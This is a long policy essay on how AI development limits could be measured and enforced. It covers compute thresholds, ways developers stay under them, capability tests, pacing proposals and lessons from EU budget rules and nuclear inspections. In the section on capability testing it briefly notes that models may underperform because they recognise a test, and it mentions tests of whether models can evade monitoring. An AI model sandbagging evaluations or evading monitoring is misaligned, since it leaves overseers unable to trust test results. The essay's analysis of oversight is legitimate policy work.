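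### Starting with a small penalty

An enforcer whose only penalty is severe will often do nothing. It would be better to have a range of penalties, starting with ones that an official can impose routinely. For example, a developer that failed to answer a request for information might pay 0.1% of its yearly turnover for each month of delay. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would pay $20 million in the first month and $240 million over a year. If the company still refused to answer, the enforcer could delay its next release, and after that suspend a model already on sale.

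The early penalties would also help justify the later ones, because the enforcer could show a court that milder measures had failed. New York's law has a limited version of such a scale, since its maximum penalty triples after the first violation, but both amounts are too small to matter to a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

Gradual escalation suits a breach that continues for months. If a model is already attacking other companies' computers, the enforcer must be able to suspend it before deciding on the fine.

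## Who measures the limit, and who may move it

An enforcer has to show that a developer crossed a limit before it can impose a penalty. The developer usually supplies the measurement and can sometimes also change the limit.

### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate its training compute before training begins. For most current models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

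A model with 200 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is six times the EU threshold but only 60% of California's.

The result also depends on what the developer has to count. Both laws include later stages such as reinforcement learning. If the developer uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP in those stages, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model passes California's threshold too. The EU Act's preamble also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by other models), but California's definition does not mention this computation.

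A second method estimates the computation from the hardware. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10^15 operations per second, and in a long training run a chip might achieve 40% of its rated speed. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about 87 days to perform 6 × 10^25 operations. An auditor can compare the two estimates and ask about any large difference.

### Who calculates, and who can check

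Under the EU Act, the developer itself calculates whether it has to notify the AI Office. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and expect developers to make it before the main training run. The margin matters for models near the threshold, because a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

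The EU's AI Office can demand the records behind an estimate. California, unlike the EU, does not require developers to notify it, so each developer decides for itself whether the state's act covers its model.

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know how many of those hours went into one model and how many into failed experiments. When a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider has even the totals. The major developers keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, so other outsiders have to guess, and they often guess badly. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December that people outside the company had generally overestimated how much compute it used, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

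### Ways to stay under a compute threshold

A developer can distil a large model into a smaller one. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model above generates 10 trillion tokens of training material. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so this step uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the material takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The total is about half the EU threshold, even though the small model was trained on the output of one that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

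A developer could also split the work by training five specialist models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each and selling them as one product that sends each question to the right specialist. Their combined training compute would be four times the EU threshold, but no single model would reach it. An enforcer could decide to treat the product as one model, though the developer would probably contest that in court.

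A model can also become more useful after training if it spends longer reasoning about each question. Neither law counts that computation as training.

Better algorithms weaken a threshold even when nobody tries to evade it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. In two years it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold.

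### Most Claude models fall below 10^26

This decay is already visible. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models may still exceed 10^26 FLOP.

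Some of the most capable models of 2026 were therefore probably exempt from California's transparency reports. The disclosure also casts doubt on projections of how many models will pass 10^26 by 2030, because those projections rely partly on outsiders' estimates of compute.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. He has no access to OpenAI's compute figures, so this may be a guess. If he is right, it would help explain why California appears to have sued OpenAI without using SB 53.

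Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10^25 for large developers. It believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do. If so, the change would newly cover more of its own models than of theirs, which makes the proposal more credible. But at sixfold progress a year, the new threshold would be as outdated in about 15 months as the present one is now.

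### Testing what a model can do

A capability limit is tied more closely to the danger than a compute limit is. In a technical report, the Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which one group of novices simulates some of the steps in a biological attack with a model's help, and another group does so without it. The developer measures how much the model raises the novices' success rate and compares the increase with the limit in its safety framework.

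The developer often also designs and runs the test, and small choices can determine the result. A developer that would rather not find a danger can, for example, run a small study. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 16 of another 50 succeed with it. The success rate has risen from 20% to 32%, but the margin of error on that 12-point rise is about 17 points either way, so the developer can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin would be about 9 points and the effect would be significant.

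Models can also perform below their real ability because the testers used them badly or because the models recognised the test. An enforcer should therefore set the size of the study and the passing result in advance, and have someone else repeat the tests that decide whether a developer may release a model.

Combining many tests into one index makes the result harder to manipulate. But Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no existing scale measures capability in equal steps, as a thermometer does for temperature. A fixed limit can still work, because an enforcer only has to decide whether a model is above or below it. A limit that rose by five points a year could not, since five points might mean a small improvement one year and a huge one the next.

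### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a measure between compute and capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a set level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

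Perplexity falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms, so a limit based on it would not go out of date as a compute threshold does. OpenAI reports perplexity on a logarithmic scale, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's recent models score below 0.8, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

Developers may not have long to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At the new rate, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

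Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but rejected a limit based on perplexity alone, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its perplexity. According to his figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 on perplexity and 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while its o3 scored 0.902 and 149. A limit that barred models with perplexity below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

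Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness himself. He also accepted that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different test data. OpenAI calculates its figure from its internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. A common limit would need shared test data that an independent body kept secret, because a developer that had seen the data could train on it.

Kaplan would combine several measures instead, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside audits. This would be harder to game, but someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

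### Deficits that can be counted and deficits that must be estimated

EU governments have faced the same choice in measuring their budgets. The headline deficit is what a government spends minus what it collects. In principle, anyone with the accounts can calculate it, but the government supplies the accounts.

Greece joined the euro in 2001 based on a reported 1999 deficit of 1.8% of GDP. In 2004, after a change of government, the EU's statistics office found that the real figure was 3.4%, above the limit. Greece had left out military spending and overstated the surplus of its social security funds. In 2001 it also cut its reported debt by about €2.4 billion through currency swaps with Goldman Sachs at an artificial exchange rate. In October 2009 another new government raised that year's forecast deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, and the final figure was above 15%.

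The EU had known for years that it could not rely on Greek figures. In 2005 the Commission asked for the power to audit governments' statistics, but governments gave it much weaker powers. They agreed to proper inspections only in 2010, when the Greek crisis was already under way. (Fines for false figures followed in 2011.)

Even an honest headline deficit flatters a government during a boom, which is why the EU also uses the structural balance:

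structural balance = headline balance − 0.5 × output gap − one-off items

The 0.5 is typical for a European country. The output gap is how far the economy's output is above or below the level it could sustain, as a percentage of that level. Suppose a government has a headline deficit of 2.5% of GDP and no one-off items. Its structural deficit is 3.5% if output is 2% above the sustainable level, and 1.5% if output is 2% below it.

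Nobody can observe an economy's sustainable level of output, so competent economists may disagree about whether a government should cut spending. In 2007 Spain had a budget surplus of about 2% of GDP and seemed in excellent shape. Economists later concluded that a property boom had pushed the economy well above its sustainable level. In 2016 eight finance ministers, including those of Italy and Spain, asked the European Commission to change how it estimated that level. A higher estimate would have made their structural deficits look smaller.

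Compute is like a government's headline deficit in that an auditor can count it, but a developer can arrange its work to lower the total. A capability test is more like the structural balance. It measures something more relevant, but its result depends on judgements the developer has good reason to contest.

### How governments loosened the Pact in 2005

Governments can also change the rule instead of disputing the measurement. In November 2003, ministers spared France and Germany a formal notice. In March 2005, EU leaders, including those of France and Germany, agreed to loosen the Pact.

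| | Before 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Recession exemption | Output normally had to fall by at least 2% in a year | Any fall, or a long period of very weak growth |
| Other excuses | Few specified | A list including research spending and the costs of European unification |
| Time to correct a deficit | Normally one year after the finding | Up to two years in special circumstances, with further extensions after unexpected shocks |
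| Long-term target | A budget close to balance or in surplus | A separate target for each country, with a structural deficit of up to 1% of GDP for some |

The exemptions applied only if the deficit was temporary and close to 3%. The item about unification helped Germany, which was still paying large sums to its eastern states.

There was a good economic case for the reform, because the old rules could force a government to cut spending while its economy was barely growing. Leaders also added a requirement to improve the structural balance by 0.5% of GDP a year. But the European Central Bank said it was "seriously concerned" about the changes. The new rules relied more on estimates and special circumstances, which gave governments more to dispute.

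The new rules also applied to cases that were already open. Germany missed the 2005 deadline it had promised to meet, and in March 2006 ministers finally gave it formal notice and a new deadline of 2007. Both countries had deficits below 3% by the end of 2006, but strong growth had helped, so their recovery is weak evidence on whether the looser rules worked better.

A rule may need changing because nobody can comply with it, and a government or company that has just broken it will often know why. But even when the rule is sound, the violator will claim that nobody can comply with it.

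### Four ways to slow AI research

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

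The letter did not propose a specific limit. About a week later, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario suggested several in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It calls them tentative, and the numbers are examples:

1. **A pause.** Developers temporarily stop improving their most capable models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their compute to serve outside customers.
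2. **Compute shares.** Developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. This leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. **An age limit.** Developers may use an AI model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate the chance that a developer's work will cause an existential catastrophe, and the developer must keep it below about 1% a month.

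The group sees the pause as a stopgap until one of the others is ready. The other three leave officials with increasing amounts of discretion:

| Option | What an auditor checks | How a developer could game it | Discretion for the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shares | Records of what each chip was doing, and whether the safety work was published | Pay an outside company to generate training data, or label capability research as safety research | Low, except when approving secrecy for some safety work |
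| Age limit | Which models staff and agents use, and for what | Describe research as testing or monitoring, or keep updating an old model | Moderate, because the auditor must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | The developer's models, safeguards, plans and management | Hide bad news or press assessors for lower estimates | High, because the limit is a matter of expert opinion |

### Auditing shares of compute

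The proposed shares would require a large change. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured its own compute use for one week in July and found that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety. The proposed 25% is a share of all compute, including the compute used to serve customers.

Publication is meant to spare auditors from judging which research is really about safety. A developer that did capability research with its published share would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. However, a developer may keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its newest models. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some exceptions, and would start with a share of only about 5% so that mistakes in the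 design do little harm.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the record-keeping in more detail:

1. The developer logs every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip, the time and the data used.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and classifies each job, using both AI and human reviewers. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also helps safety.
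3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as something else.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen warn that a developer under strong pressure to cheat could defeat this basic version. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 5% that the AI Futures proposal leaves for capability research. In that case, a developer could use more than twice its allowance without an auditor being sure it had broken the limit. The method would be far better at catching a developer that used 40% of its compute for capability research.

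They suggest first putting the disclosure in a developer's SB 53 framework, then moving it to financial filings or another document that carries real liability. California's low penalties support their caution.

The classification will still cause arguments. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) recommends treating doubtful work as capability research, since a developer can relabel its projects as safety work. The safest definition would count everything a developer does as capability research, but then the developer would gain nothing by moving compute to safety.

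### Age limits and risk ceilings

The nine-month age limit works like the wait that Amodei proposed in November, but it lasts at least three times as long. A developer could sell a new model during those nine months, so the public would see what the model could do before the developer used it to build a successor. The rule would have to specify whether each update restarts the nine months. Otherwise a developer could keep improving a model that was officially nine months old.

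The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option in principle, because developers could advance quickly when it was safe and would have a reason to choose safer designs. The group admits that its example ceiling of 1% a month is extremely high. If three developers each ran that risk for a year and a half, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The group chose the figure because it fears that a stricter American limit would let China take the lead.

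The result would also depend on whose estimates counted most. Suppose three assessors put a developer's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. A simple average is 1.3%, so the developer fails. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 10% and splits the rest equally, the average is 0.75% and the developer passes. The group would use the same weights for every company, which would help prevent favouritism. But officials could still choose assessors known to be lenient or strict, and nobody could check the estimates against experience until it was too late to prevent harm.

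Compute shares are a much cruder guide to danger, and they slow careful developers as much as careless ones. But after the secrecy of the June 2026 export order, there is a good case for a rule that officials cannot easily turn against one company, at least until assessors have a track record that others can judge.

### Procedures for moving a limit

Someone will have to revise the limit, whatever it measures. A developer can revise it fastest and with the most technical knowledge, and SB 53 already lets developers rewrite their own frameworks. But when Anthropic replaced its policy in February, it showed how much a developer can give up in one revision.

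Joint limits would have the same problem if the developers decided when to raise them. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising the limits as safety improved. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they specified no number, deadline or referee.

An agency can revise a limit after giving notice. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and member governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Companies and the public can see the change coming and argue about it. But if algorithms improve sixfold a year, developers become about 2.4 times as efficient during those six months. The threshold has not moved since the Act came into force in August 2024. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^25 FLOP by August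 2026 what had taken 3.6 × 10^26 two years earlier.

An automatic review at least keeps officials from forgetting to reconsider the limit. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though the legislature can ignore the recommendation.

A stronger version would work like the reverse majority vote, with the threshold changing by formula unless the agency published reasons to stop it. If the formula divided a threshold of 10^26 by six every year, after three years it would be about 4.6 × 10^23, which a start-up could reach with less than $1 million of rented chips. The rule would therefore need to exempt companies below a minimum level of revenue or research spending, and the agency would need to correct the factor if algorithms improved more slowly than expected.

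Tighter limits should also take effect sooner than looser ones. An agency could tighten a limit at short notice when it discovers a new danger. If it loosens one, the new limit should cover only models that developers start to train afterwards, so that no developer can escape the consequences of a breach by persuading the agency to rewrite the rule. If EU leaders had followed this principle in 2005, France and Germany would have had to finish their existing cases under the old rules. When an old rule is so badly designed that enforcing it would do harm, an independent panel could exempt one model and publish its reasons, while the limit stayed in place for all other models.

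## How far the lessons from governments carry over to AI companies

The EU's experience with its budget rules suggests four lessons for AI. Peers go easy on one another, large members escape punishment, whoever brings a case should not have political dealings with the accused, and small penalties that are likely to be imposed work better than large ones that may not be. Each lesson applies to AI developers only if the cause of the problem in Europe is also present in AI.

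### Peers who are also competitors

Finance ministers had little to gain from punishing one another, and each might need leniency later. AI developers compete for customers, so they could profit from a rival's suspension.

Suppose developers vote on suspending one of their number. The suspension would cost that developer sales worth L, which its n rivals would share equally. A rival that votes to suspend gains L/n, but it may also make its own suspension more likely one day. If its vote raises that chance by r, and its own suspension would cost the same amount, it will vote to suspend only if

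L/n > r × L, which means r < 1/n

With 11 rivals, r has to be below about 9%, but with two it can be as high as 50%. A body of a dozen developers would therefore tend to be lenient, while in a body of three, two might act together against the third. Independent governors would help with both problems.

The problem largely disappears when a court decides. In July 2005, less than two years after ministers spared France over its deficit, the European Court of Justice ordered France to pay €20 million for failing to stop sales of undersized fish, plus about €58 million for every further six months of non-compliance. Fishing matters much less to a government than its budget does, but the case suggests that France escaped in 2003 because ministers were voting, and not simply because it was a large sovereign state.

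### Prosecutors who need the accused

AI enforcers have conflicts like the one the European Commission faces in budget cases. The AI Office has to take American tariffs into account, and the US Commerce Secretary answers to a president who wants American AI companies to succeed. The case for separating the technical finding from the political decision therefore carries over well to AI.

Enforcement against AI developers has one advantage over enforcement against governments, because several authorities can act. When the Commission declined to propose a fine for a deficit, nobody else could propose one. A developer that the Commission spares may still face California's Attorney General. If three authorities each had an independent 30% chance of pursuing a breach, the chance that at least one did so would be about 66%. In practice they would rely on much of the same evidence, so the chance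 would be lower, but still higher than with one enforcer.

### Small penalties and irreversible harm

Ministers hesitated to fine governments partly because a fine makes a deficit worse. Enforcers should find it easier to impose large fines on AI companies, because fining them doesn't make their models more dangerous.

Small penalties can work very well if they are nearly certain. In the EU's carbon market, a company that emits more than its permits allow pays €100 per tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still obtain the missing permits. The penalty applies without a vote by ministers. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, although the scheme is not the only cause.

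Christoph proposes a similar market for training compute. A regulator would cap the total compute used for high-stakes training, and developers would buy and sell permits to use it. Safer developers would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP might need permits for only 5 × 10^25 FLOP if independent evaluators were satisfied with the safeguards, and for 2 × 10^26 FLOP if they were not. Random audits and rising penalties would make it cheaper to comply than to cheat.

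A price suits harm that builds up gradually, such as carbon emissions, where one extra tonne does very little damage, but not damage that may be permanent. Christoph accepts that the comparison with carbon has limits because "compute is not harm". The carbon market is a better guide to handling frequent, minor breaches such as late reports and missing records.

### Where companies differ from governments

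The first three differences below make AI developers easier to police than governments, and the other four make them harder to police.

| | A government's budget | A developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | The treaty bars most lawsuits over deficits | Courts can penalise the company and order changes |
| Stopping the activity | Nobody can close a finance ministry | A state can require a licence or suspend a model |
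| Number to watch | 27 governments | About a dozen leading developers |
| Evidence | Mostly public accounts | Mostly records and tests inside the company |
| Speed | Yearly budgets | New capabilities within weeks |
| Damage | Later budgets can usually repair it | It may be permanent |
| Outside interests | Other governments want the limit respected | The home government may want its company to win |

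Slowness is a serious problem for any procedure copied from the budget rules. Even the unusually fast case against Bulgaria will have taken five months to reach a finding. OpenAI's models may take about as long to reach the level at which its chief scientist expects transformative new abilities.

Home governments also have a reason to be lenient that the Commission never had. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. An official who delayed a leading American developer by two months might seem to give up a quarter to half of that lead. The group thinks this overstates the loss, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. That is still a guess, and a president who fears losing the race may not want to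 rely on it.

### Would a large developer escape like France?

France was protected in 2003 because it had allies with votes and because other governments needed its cooperation. No AI developer votes in the US government or the Commission, but a government may depend on a developer for military work, public services or economic growth.

Experience with banks and auditors suggests that a developer could avoid prosecution if a conviction would harm many other people. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, and prosecutors became more cautious about charging large companies. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money, but avoided a conviction by agreeing to pay $1.9 billion. The US Attorney General,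 Eric Holder, told senators the next year that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

Boeing is probably the closest comparison, because it is a leading American exporter and a major defence contractor. The US government was willing to stop the use of a dangerous Boeing product for a long time, but much less willing to see the company convicted. After the second 737 MAX crash in 2019, it grounded the aircraft two days after China did and kept it grounded for 20 months. Prosecutors later charged Boeing with fraud, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request.

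There are few examples in AI so far. The June 2026 order against Anthropic and California's suit against OpenAI show that governments have acted against both companies despite their importance. But Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, and the suit against OpenAI is undecided. Neither case shows what would happen to a developer that the government relied on and liked.

AI models are easier to replace than aircraft, which should make them easier to suspend. Airlines wait years for new planes, while many software companies can switch to another developer's model fairly quickly. A developer can also keep selling its previous model while the government suspends the newest one. The hardest case would be a specialised military system that no competitor could replace for a year. Governments could reduce that problem by keeping a second supplier and testing the switch in advance.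 Otherwise, the developer may not believe an official who threatens to suspend the model.

### When states enforce a compute limit on their own developers

Suppose the United States and China agree on a compute limit, and each promises to enforce it on its own companies. An American court can punish an American developer that breaks the law, but it cannot help China if the US government has secretly approved the breach. The governments would have to judge each other's compliance, as EU finance ministers do.

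Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty for this situation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent AI far more capable than people until researchers can make it safe. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP.

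The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about a week to perform 10^22. A small hidden cluster could therefore still train models that were supposed to have approval.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, initially with the United States and China as its only members, and a technical body would do the daily work. Enforcement would run as follows:

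1. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government gives the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
2. If one country suspects another of a breach, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
3. If the explanation is not good enough, the Council can order an inspection of the suspected site. The accused must then give access within 24 hours.
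4. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.
5. As a last resort, any member country with credible evidence can take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware.

The rule for declared training is strong because the training can't go ahead unless both countries agree. For hidden training, the need for agreement is a weakness, because the Council needs consensus to order an inspection and, on a plain reading, to find a breach. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own secret data centre. Each would still have its own intelligence services, but if the other's explanation was unsatisfactory, it would have few options between imposing its own sanctions and using sabotage or force. The budget rules had a similar gap, with little between warnings and fines that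 nobody wanted to use.

Scher and colleagues argue that no treaty can stop a country from protecting itself, and that explicit rules would at least limit the use of force. A country would have to name its targets publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The Council would review each action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto criticism of its own strike.

### Bargaining without a referee

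The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a different structure. The blogger hardlyworking1 sets out its main steps in *Executive summary*. Countries declare their computing facilities and pause training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under rules that require all frontier companies to publish their algorithms. The United States and China also arrange to be able to destroy each other's AI computing power, each knowing that the other could retaliate.

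The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one of its scenarios, a Chinese company discovers how to make models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider this safe but American regulators disagree, so the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. A country would be reluctant to risk its economy without knowing how the other side would make such decisions.

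The essay also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country might also threaten to destroy computing power for unrelated reasons, especially if its own economy relied less on AI.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be much better than none, and invited critics to propose a better procedure. The reply is fair, but procedures can fail too. The essay cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes as a model. Its appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

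Checking compliance is also harder when a state is the one cheating. The AI Futures Project points out that a government is better able than a company to tamper with equipment in its data centres or interfere with the supply of parts. The two countries would also struggle to agree on auditors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests technical solutions, including monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility that could check a country's records without revealing its secrets.

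Better monitoring would help establish what happened. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring cannot give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. The record of the budget rules supports him. In 2003 everyone knew that France and Germany were over the limit, and ministers still declined to act.

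### Nuclear inspectors and the governments above them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It separates inspection from political decisions more clearly than the budget rules do. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to a board of 35 governments, including those most advanced in nuclear technology. If the board finds a breach, it must inform the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

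| | IAEA | Scher and colleagues' draft | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | The agency's inspectors | A technical body, with American and Chinese intelligence services | Governments, with published research that anyone can examine |
| Who decides on a breach? | 35 governments, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining |
| What follows? | A report to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Loss of chips, sanctions or, finally, force | Further bargaining or the destruction of computing power |

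Findlay (2016) shows in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* that the Board does not automatically report breaches to the Security Council, although the statute makes reporting sound automatic. He describes the Board's "natural reluctance" to report a fellow member, and says it may decline to do so even when a breach is clear. In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly produced small amounts of nuclear material that could be used in weapons. The Board accepted the government's assurance that it had not known, and made no formal finding.

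Politics also influenced the technical report on Iran. In 2003 the Bush administration wanted the agency to use the word "non-compliance", which it hoped would send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want that finding yet. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, took legal advice and used "breaches" instead. The Board did not formally find non-compliance until September 2005.

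In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, defends the delay because it gave diplomats time to pursue an Iranian offer to suspend uranium enrichment. He also opposes letting the director general decide alone, because ElBaradei openly disliked the idea of a finding against Iran and would probably never have made one. This is a good objection to relying on a single neutral expert. A panel that had to publish its evidence and any dissent would be harder for one person to steer.

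The Board's voting rule has worked better than the EU's did in 2003. On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). The motion needed only a majority of those voting. Under the EU's old rule, which required two-thirds of the available votes, it would have needed 24 of the Board's 35 votes and failed by one.

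The referral then reached the UN Security Council, where Iran has powerful supporters. Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the expert panel meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. The panel had never started work. Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Council members also disagree about whether the sanctions still apply. A team of willing countries could monitor them instead, like the one that took over after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

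The Iranian case should also worry supporters of Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes damaged Iran's facilities, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has not had access to key sites since then and cannot say what has happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Strikes on data centres could also leave outsiders knowing less about what remains, and they would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

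A less violent option is "offline licensing", one of the hardware controls proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Chips would stop working unless their owner obtained a new licence at regular intervals. An accused country could not protect itself by blocking a vote, because it would need a vote in its favour to keep its chips running. But a hostile rival could shut down a law-abiding country's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. It would be safer to let a majority of many countries decide on renewals than to leave the decision to the United States or China alone, though both may refuse to give other countries that power.

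### The case for rejecting the comparison

The lessons from the budget rules mostly don't carry over to a developer that faces an independent prosecutor and a court. Companies, unlike governments, are not sovereign, so a state can arrest their executives, seize their servers and close them down. The fish case suggests that even governments are easier to punish when a prosecutor and a court are involved. But the lessons do carry over when the state depends on the developer or hopes it will beat a foreign rival, because officials then have the same kind of reason not to enforce the law as finance ministers did. They also carry over to international limits, where the parties are governments again.

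People who expect AI to threaten human survival have a different objection. Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, the long debate over fines for excessive deficits is irrelevant, because nobody would survive to collect a fine. This is a strong reason to act before training or release. But someone would still have to refuse permission, and an official who must stop a national champion on uncertain evidence will be under more pressure than any finance minister was in 2003.
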